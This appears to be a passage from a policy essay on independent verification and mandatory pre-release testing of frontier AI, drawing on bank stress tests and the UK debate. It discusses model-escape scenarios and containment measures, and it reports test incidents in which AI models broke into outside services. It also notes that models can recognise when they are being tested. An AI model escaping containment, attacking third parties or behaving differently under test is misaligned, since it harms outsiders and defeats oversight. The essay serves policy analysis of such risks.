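Plants were assigned to the new arrangement at random, so this is strong evidence that the old one produced false reports. The researchers introduced several changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure pollution than to reassess whether a shutdown plan is adequate.

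Credit ratings provide a comparison in which little changed except who paid for them. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

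ARI's design is closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would use to pay verifiers. Verifiers would have to rotate, staff could not move freely between reviewers and developers, and a marked difference between two reviews of the same developer would prompt an investigation. In Massachusetts, the developer would pay evaluators at market rates unless public or pooled funding became available, and could not make the fee depend on the result. Evaluators could still hope to be hired again, but they would have to tell the attorney general about their funding and any other recent work for the developer.

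ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. With only about five very large developers, the cap can't be strict, because a firm that did no other work would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them even if it reviewed all five. Paying reviewers from a common fund helps more, because a developer that can't withhold the money has less influence over the reviewer.

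Repeat checks by the regulator may help even where developers still pay their verifiers. Suppose a lenient verifier overlooks ten faults, and the regulator independently checks a random 20% of the items it passed. The regulator then has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of catching at least one of the faults. Evidence from accounting supports such checks. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the American audit regulator could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail than auditors in countries that barred its inspectors.

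For AI, the regulator could plant known faults, such as an alarm that has been secretly disconnected, and count how many the verifier finds.

### Whether government examiners are more independent

Government review removes the problem of fees but not of influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre that tests AI models, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office at its request. An administration that wanted a model released, or wanted to punish its developer, could pressure those officials.

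Examiners who work inside a company can also come to share its point of view. ARI and the unsigned November framework both take the supervision of large banks as a model. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from finance professor David Beim, who found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating examiners would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

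The supply of skilled staff is another constraint. ARI expects that the government could maintain deep expertise but could not continuously examine every developer in every risk area, so ARI's plan would add private verifiers as the workload grew. The plan would work without them, which is sensible because, as ARI acknowledges, no healthy market for them exists. If a law relied on private verifiers from the start, developers could have to choose among a few inexperienced firms.

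### A procedure for several groups

None of these designs sets out how customers, workers and the public would take part in a review. The invented developer could use the following 30-day procedure for its escape plan, though nobody has tested it on an AI company:

1. On day 1, a chair appointed by the regulator invites 12 people: a government examiner, a licensed verifier, a technical evaluator, two scientists with no funding from the company, three customers, two workers elected by their colleagues, and two members of the public drawn by lot. One customer is a hospital, and one worker does night shifts. The developer can object to a conflict of interest but can't choose anyone.
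2. By day 3, all 12 receive the scenario, the plan, the drill results and a list of everything withheld. Only the examiner, the verifier and the evaluator see the model and its exact weaknesses.
3. By day 15, each reviewer submits written findings, before any discussion, so that the others don't simply follow the most confident expert.
4. On day 18, they meet. The chair records each finding, the evidence for it, and who disagrees and why. A majority can't delete a dissent.
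5. By day 25, the developer answers every finding. It either accepts the finding and names a person and a date for the repair, or rejects it with reasons. If a fault could let the model escape now, testing stops at once and the developer has 24 hours to answer.
6. On day 30, the chair publishes the findings, the dissents and the answers. Six months later, the verifier checks the promised repairs.

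The record of the meeting might include these entries:

| Finding | Raised by | Disagreement | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign cloud provider still can't identify callers | Night-shift engineer | None | Accepted: agree on a code within two weeks, then test it at night |
| The backup model misreads medication lists | Hospital | The verifier considers this the hospital's problem | Accepted: repair within 30 days |
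| One drill a year should cover theft by an employee | Other worker | The payment firm fears more interruptions | Accepted, outside business hours |
| A 1% limit on escape attempts is too high | A scientist and both members of the public | The evaluator considers the network limit sufficient | Rejected: both safeguards would have to fail |

The last disagreement is unresolved, but the regulator can now see that it depends on whether the two safeguards fail independently, and could order a test of that. If the model later escaped, the record would also show that the company was warned and how it replied.

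### Publishing conclusions without the dangerous details

Readers of a public report need to know that a filter against biological weapons failed, how hard it was to defeat, and whether the company has repaired it, but not the wording that defeated it. The report might state that one of ten specialists found a reusable method within 40 hours, that the company repaired the filter three days later, and that a new team then failed to defeat it. Only the regulator and the reviewers checking the repair would receive the method.

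Companies could misuse this kind of secrecy to hide embarrassing information. The Massachusetts amendment therefore has the evaluator assess whether the developer's redactions are appropriate and how much they matter. The evaluator also publishes its own report within 30 days of delivering it, instead of leaving publication to the company. The public version could give a category for each redaction, such as "attack method" or "trade secret", and record whether the evaluator agreed.

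The developer could also file the full report with the regulator and publish the report's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single word would produce a different code, so nobody could rewrite the restricted version undetected after an accident. Some details need protection for only a limited time. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, and reviewers could set a similar period for weaknesses the developer can fix.

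The standard should be public, even if some of the tests are secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without knowing the standard, outsiders can't tell what a pass means, and developers can't easily challenge a failure.

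### The case for involving more people

Experts can overlook things that local people know well. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, British officials restricted the sale of sheep from the hills of Cumbria. They expected the contamination to fall within about three weeks, but they had relied on knowledge of a different type of soil. The last restrictions ended only in 2012. *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes how scientists also ran an experiment on sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

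AI developers have had similar blind spots. For example, an OpenAI team saw a warning in May, but the company's leaders missed its significance. A reviewer who interviewed only managers could have missed it too.

Workers will speak openly only if the law protects them. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups cited several whistleblower accounts to support their call for mandatory independent audits. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Massachusetts amendment would forbid contracts that stop employees responsible for catastrophic risk from making protected disclosures. This wording might not cover the night-shift engineer. A better rule would protect everyone with a part in the plan.

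People who bear a risk should be heard on how much of it is acceptable. This matters most under a standard like the FRONTIER Act's, where a private firm must weigh the risk of catastrophe against benefits on everyone else's behalf. Two members of the public can't represent a country, but they can make the company explain its choice to people it doesn't employ.

*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2002) examined 239 American cases in which agencies had involved outside groups in environmental decisions. Most showed some evidence that the participants had improved the decision or contributed new information. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from so many cases, because it came from case studies by other writers, who may have preferred to report successes.

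### Delay, leaks, capture and lack of expertise

A 30-day review would take up more than 40% of the ten weeks between Anthropic's Mythos models. If the company had to wait for it, the delay would be serious and could tempt developers to hold reviews only for show. But most of the work doesn't depend on the finished model. Customers can check their backups and workers can check the telephone numbers during training, and urgent repairs should never be held up for a meeting.

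Leaks become more likely as more people learn a secret. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 12 reviewers and 3% with three. This is a good reason to show attack methods to very few reviewers, but not to hide a hospital's backup plan.

Reviewers from outside the industry can have conflicts of interest. A customer may oppose a shutdown that would interrupt its business, a worker may own shares in the company, and a campaign group may take money from a rival developer. Requiring reviewers to declare such interests would help readers judge the findings. Choosing members of the public by lottery makes it harder for a company to fill a review panel with its supporters.

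Lack of expertise is a stronger objection to a vote than to a review. A hospital manager can't tell whether 300 test runs are enough, and ten non-specialists could outvote the only two people who understood the network. In the procedure above, nobody votes on whether the model is safe. The hospital manager says how long the wards could work without the model, which the evaluator can't judge.

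## How a regulator would set, mark and enforce the tests

A regulator who receives the results of a developer's drill has to decide whether they are good enough, and what to do if they aren't. Bank supervisors have made similar decisions regularly since the 2008 financial crisis, and their stress tests are the best-developed model for AI. No AI regulator yet sets the same stress test for every developer.

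### The 2009 test of American banks

A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors, and a bank that runs out of capital is insolvent. In early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks were close to insolvency. Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that many banks couldn't credibly say how much they might lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. Barr worked at the Treasury at the time and later became a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

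The Federal Reserve and two other regulators responded by testing the 19 largest banks at once. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, describes the procedure, which had six main steps:

1. Supervisors wrote two scenarios for the next two years. The baseline followed what most forecasters expected. The "more adverse" scenario had a deeper recession and a steeper fall in house prices.
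2. They gave every bank the same ranges of likely loss rates. In the adverse scenario, these were 3–4% for prime mortgages and 21–28% for subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers. A bank could use other rates if it had evidence for them.
3. Each bank estimated its own losses and earnings.
4. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks checking the estimates. They questioned managers, compared the banks with one another, corrected optimistic assumptions and ran their own models.
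5. They worked out how much capital each bank would have at the end of 2010 and compared it with a pass mark.
6. They published every bank's result on 7 May. A bank that fell short had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out.

To pass, a bank needed main capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. It also needed common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 4% of those assets. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $55 billion of common equity. In the adverse scenario it loses $80 billion and earns $50 billion, which leaves $25 billion of common equity, or 2.5%. The 4% minimum is $40 billion, so the bank has to raise $15 billion.

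According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 banks would have lost about $600 billion in the adverse scenario. They would have lost 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in any two years since 1920. Nine banks had enough capital. The other ten were $185 billion short at the end of 2008 but had since covered about $110 billion, mostly by selling assets and restructuring their capital, so they still had to raise $75 billion.

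Nine of the ten raised it privately by the deadline, and bank shares recovered. Barr calls the test "remarkably successful", but he helped to run the rescue, and the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and lending heavily at the time. Share prices are a more direct check. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but learned from the test by how much.

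### The yearly tests

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the tests permanent. The Federal Reserve now projects most losses with its own models, using data from the banks. In good years borrowers look safer than they are, so the Fed makes unemployment in the severe scenario peak at 10% or more. Until 2020, it could stop a bank from paying dividends if the bank's capital or planning was inadequate. Since then, each bank has had to meet an extra capital requirement equal to the fall in its capital ratio in the test plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%.

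Large banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more since the crisis. Regulators tightened other capital rules over the same period, so not all of the rise is due to the tests. Turk (2020), in *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies*, argues that the yearly tests rarely produce new information and don't measure how one bank's failure would spread to others. Turk would use them to test the regulators' rules instead. If a bank follows every rule and still fails the test, the rules are probably too weak. An AI regulator could use failures the same way, since a developer might comply with its whole safety framework and still let a model escape.

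The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows another limit of stress tests. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bank's bonds. The Federal Reserve had not yet included the bank in its stress tests, and a test might well have missed the problem because the Fed's main scenario that year assumed falling interest rates. The Fed has since made more use of extra scenarios that don't affect capital requirements.

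### Which parts AI already has

| | Bank tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenarios | Supervisors write them for every bank | Each company writes its own |
| A measurable quantity | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Separate measures, such as escape rates and response times |
| A way to turn a scenario into a loss | Models based on decades of loan records | No comparable record |
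| A pass mark | The same method for every bank | Each company sets its own |
| A remedy | Raise capital or pay smaller dividends | Under the EU Code, restrict the model or add safeguards |

A regulator could most easily add common scenarios and pass marks, because writing them requires no new science. Estimating the loss a scenario would cause is much harder, for the same reasons that worst-case estimates are so uncertain.

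Remedies also need more attention than they usually get. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper on bank tests written to inform AI policy, Judge points out that regulators could be strict in 2009 because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise capital itself. Without such a backstop, regulators hesitate to publish bad results, since the news could start the panic they are trying to prevent.

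An AI regulator could face the same problem. If the only remedy for a failed test were to switch off the invented developer's service, 40,000 businesses would suffer, and an official might be tempted to pass a model that should fail. Smaller remedies would make an honest result easier to announce. The regulator could cap the speed of the test network, suspend one ability, or keep a new model off the internet until the alarm works. A tested backup for the most critical customers would serve a similar purpose to the Treasury's money.

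Judge's paper is one of eight case studies that Microsoft commissioned on testing in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) contrasts strict approval before release, which is safer but slow to adapt, with the more flexible testing used in banking and cybersecurity. The distinction is useful, though Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from more flexible testing.

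### What could stand in for capital

Capital suits stress testing because it absorbs losses whatever their cause, and a bank with too little can add more. No AI safeguard is as versatile, so a regulator would probably need several measures. The pass marks below are only examples.

| Measure | Danger it covers | Example of a pass mark | Remedy for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time margin: how long the harm takes, divided by how long staff need to stop it | Escape or theft of the weights | At least 2 | Slow the connection or shorten the chain of decisions |
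| Attack effort: expert hours spent without defeating a filter | Misuse by customers | 400 hours | Repair the filter or restrict access |
| Backup coverage: share of critical customers who can work through an outage | A sudden shutdown | All 200, for 24 hours | Add backup capacity |
| Money set aside | Losses of people outside the company | The worst-case estimate | Buy insurance or post a bond |

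The time margin is most like capital, because a regulator can tell a company how far short it is and let it choose the cheapest way to make up the difference. The invented developer's model takes about 27 minutes to copy out. If the company needs 65 minutes to decide to cut the connection, its margin is 27 divided by 65, or 0.4, and it fails. If an alarm and an engineer can cut the connection within 16.5 minutes, the margin rises to 1.6, which still fails. If the company keeps the 65-minute chain but limits the connection to 2 gigabits per second, a copy takes 133 minutes and the company just passes, with a margin of 2.05.

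The time margin doesn't help with a danger that has no measurable speed, such as a user who already has instructions for making a virus. Extra capital can also make up for bad loans of any kind, but these safeguards can't substitute for one another. A good backup doesn't make up for a broken alarm, so a developer should have to pass each measure separately.

Any pass mark will look somewhat arbitrary. Bernanke conceded in 2009 that no measure of adequate capital was universally accepted. Supervisors chose 6% partly because it was an existing standard that investors understood. An AI regulator could start with a simple figure like 2 and raise it if staff often took longer than planned in drills.

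### Who writes the scenarios, and who sees them

If every developer faces the same scenario, the regulator can compare their answers and notice that one claims to need five minutes for a task that takes the others an hour. Bernanke reports that such comparisons helped supervisors spot unreliable estimates. But a common scenario may miss a weakness that only one company has, such as an old login system. Bank supervisors set their own scenarios and also review the stress tests that banks design for themselves. An AI regulator could do the same, with perhaps three common scenarios and two from each company.

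The more a company knows about a test in advance, the easier the test is to game. Barr reports that in the late 2010s some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession unlikely. They cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but gave little protection, because renewing them in an actual recession would have been too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr does not name the banks or estimate the total effect, and he uses the example to argue against disclosure, but it shows that large companies will exploit a predictable test.

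A test can also become outdated if the regulator has to consult the companies before changing it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market, passed their regulator's stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the government later spent about $190 billion keeping them solvent. The regulator had used a published model it had not updated for years.

In December 2024, banking associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of its models and scenarios. The Fed responded by proposing to disclose both and invite public comment. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* sets out arguments on each side. Academics and risk managers might point out dangers that supervisors had missed, and banks could plan better if they understood what drove their results. But if banks could predict the scenarios,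 they could more easily prepare for those alone.

Barr, who opposed the change, expects most comments to come from banks objecting to whatever raises their requirements, and few to point out where the models are too lenient. Turk had already argued that the most important parts of the tests should stay secret.

Secrecy matters even more for AI, because a developer could train its model on a published test, and the model might then pass without being any safer. Developers still need to know the standard, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the pass marks, the scoring method, past scenarios and the dangers the next test will cover. The regulator would keep the details secret, such as which alarm is broken and which cloud provider can't be reached.

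Changing the scenarios each year would also reduce the risk that every company prepares for the same danger and neglects the rest. The American Action Forum warns that banks may adjust their portfolios to one official idea of a crisis, shifting risk to less regulated markets. It gives no figures, but something similar could plausibly happen in AI. If the official scenario were always an escape, developers would probably become good at cutting network connections and pay less attention to election manipulation.

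### Grades, timing and penalties

A pass-fail test gives a clear result but little reason to exceed the minimum. Grades reward further improvement, as the bank tests have done since 2020 by giving each bank its own capital requirement. For AI, a strict pass mark suits irreversible failures, such as a complete copy of the weights leaving the company, while grades suit the quality of a backup service, where each improvement helps some customers.

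Serious consequences also give companies more reason to game or dispute the test. Barr would therefore stop using the results to set capital requirements, and would raise the fixed requirements to compensate. Supervisors could then change the scenarios freely and learn more from them. An AI regulator could attach penalties to a few well-understood tests, such as the dummy upload, and use newer ones only to gather information until they prove reliable.

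A yearly test would be often enough for much of a developer's organisation, but new models arrive too quickly for it. Anthropic's recent Mythos models came about ten weeks apart, as long as the whole 2009 exercise took. The regulator could test a developer's staff, alarms and backups once a year, without notice, and again after major changes. Each new model would go through a shorter set of tests before anyone used it inside the company.

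The 2009 deadlines would need to change too. Six months is reasonable for building a backup service, but a company with a broken alarm should stop risky tests the same day. Fines must also be large enough to deter violations. If a safeguard costs $5 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering that it is missing, a company saves money on average by leaving it out unless the fine exceeds $25 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that.

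### How a plan becomes a fantasy document

A company can pass a paper review with a plan that would never work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant and surviving a nuclear war. Nobody had done any of these things on the scale described, so the planners relied on comparisons with smaller or different events. The plans helped persuade the public, and often the organisations themselves, that the danger was under control. Clarke thought many of the planners believed what they wrote, which makes a fantasy document harder to detect than a fraud.

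BP's oil-spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which American regulators approved in 2009, had a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest estimated rate at which the Deepwater Horizon well leaked the following year. That was more than pessimistic enough, but the plan also stated that BP's contractors had the equipment to recover about 490,000 barrels a day. By the government's 2010 estimate, skimming vessels recovered roughly 3% of the 4.9 million barrels leaked. That is about 150,000 barrels over the whole 87-day spill, less than a third of the plan's figure for a single day.

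The plan also listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live in the Gulf, and its contacts included an expert who had died four years earlier. Members of Congress found that three other oil companies' plans mentioned walruses too. Regulators had approved all of these plans, so an official who only checks that every section is filled in will probably miss a fantasy document.

An examiner reading an AI developer's plan should look for these signs:

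- It promises something that nobody has done, even in a drill.
- It relies on people who have never agreed to help, such as a foreign cloud provider's night staff.
- It contains details that belong to another company or an older model.
- Changing the worst-case figure tenfold would not change any other part of the plan.
- Every scenario ends with the plan working.
- The staff who would carry it out have not read it.
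- Nobody can name a purchase, a hire or a delayed release that resulted from it.

An examiner can check several of these in an afternoon by calling five telephone numbers picked at random from the plan and asking the engineer on duty what they would do first. Changing one of the plan's assumptions, as bank regulators did with resolution plans, takes longer but reveals more.

None of these signs proves that a plan is useless. A new company may have no drills to cite, and a first plan for an unfamiliar danger has to include some guesses. A company can say which parts of its plan it has tested and which it hasn't, and a regulator should reward it for doing so. If admitting a gap always led to a fine, companies would hide their doubts.

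### The case for compulsion

Supporters of a legal duty argue that voluntary testing has already failed to protect people outside the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* adds that Meta disclosed another case on 6 August, in which a security firm mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access during a test and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Neither victim had agreed to take part.

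A law would also ease the competitive pressure on companies to cut testing short, because it would delay every developer's release. The evidence for this pressure is mostly indirect. Some companies have weakened their published commitments without explaining why, but competition is only one possible reason.

Voluntary arrangements also give the government no power when it disagrees with a developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute can't insist on seeing a model before release or make a company act on its findings. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. It identified ten gaps in British law, including that incident reporting isn't compulsory and that no one has the power to stop a release.

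The summer's accidents happened during tests, so they support mandatory containment more clearly than mandatory testing. A law that only required more tests could cause more such accidents. The law would also need to make companies prove that the test environment was secure before testing began.

### The case against compulsion

Opponents argue that a duty would be expensive, premature and too difficult for governments to run. Testing itself is a small part of the cost. The 30,000 test runs in the earlier example cost $2.9 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year. Delay can cost far more. If a new model would raise the revenue of a company earning $65 billion by 10%, each week's delay would cost about $125 million, and the public would wait longer for any good the model could do. A duty would therefore be much cheaper if companies could do most of the work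 during training. Turk found that complaints about banks' compliance costs and regulators' discretion were overstated, which suggests that people may exaggerate the burden on AI companies too.

A more serious problem is that the methods are immature. Bank supervisors could compare their estimates with almost 90 years of loan losses, while AI testers have few catastrophes to study and models that often identify a situation as a possible test. A poor test may also be difficult to remove once it is written into law. The experts Microsoft consulted agreed that early choices in a testing system are hard to reverse, and the mortgage companies' outdated model shows how much harm that can do.

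This objection applies less to some tests than others. Measuring how long an engineer takes to cut a connection, for example, requires no theory of how AI models behave. A legislature could make such tests compulsory now and leave the details to a regulator who can change them quickly. For less reliable tests, it could require companies only to report the results. The 2009 exercise was also new and hurried, but it still produced useful information.

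Agencies may also have too few skilled people. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, compared the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with the £80 million the AI Security Institute receives. The first figure is about 25,000 times the second. The comparison overstates the problem, because a tester doesn't need to match companies' spending on data centres.

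The staffing of the 2009 bank test gives a better idea of the work involved. At least 150 people worked for ten weeks on 19 banks, or about 79 person-weeks per bank. If five developers each released five models a year, and each model took as much work as a bank, a regulator would need about 44 full-time testers. That is manageable, but bank supervisors already had examiners inside the banks and legal access to their data. An AI regulator would start with neither, and could soon have far more models to check.

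Finding suitable people may be harder than paying for them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute pays less than private companies but has still attracted top technical talent and found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This is good evidence that a government agency can do the testing, but the institute does it with the companies' cooperation, and an agency that issued fines might get less of it.

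### The British government's position

The British government opposes a legal duty mainly because it fears losing access to foreign models. In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing before release compulsory. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that no single country could pass such a law, and that if Britain tried, it might be cut off from the most advanced models, most of which come from the United States and China (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Britain would then face the dangers of AI developed elsewhere without the best tools for defending itself.

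A minister had sounded more open to legislation in July, telling Parliament that it could eventually form part of the government's approach. The minister called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*, and said that only the United States had anything similar. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose this access, which companies give voluntarily, if a new regulator is created.

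Metreweli argued for a different approach the day before Reynolds's interview. She wants independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines, including for models whose weights anyone can download. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's fear combines two different losses. British customers could lose a product if its developer decided the market wasn't worth the cost of complying. The institute could lose its early look at new models even if the products stayed on sale. Experience in the EU is mainly evidence about the first loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU Code, so its duties did not drive them away from a large market. Britain's market is much smaller, and a developer might reasonably refuse duties in Britain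 that it accepted in the EU. A British law could reduce that risk by accepting tests already done for the EU or the United States.

There is little direct evidence on the second loss because no country has replaced voluntary access like Britain's with a legal duty. A legal power to see models would protect the institute against a company that withdrew access, but only if the company still wanted to sell in Britain. The voluntary approach does not guarantee access either. British customers lost two Anthropic models during the American restrictions of June 2026, although Britain had passed no such law.

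A British duty would also do little about models whose weights a foreign company had already published. Reynolds's argument is stronger on this point, and so is the case for the international rules the government prefers. Business Quarter reports that Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before those negotiations end.
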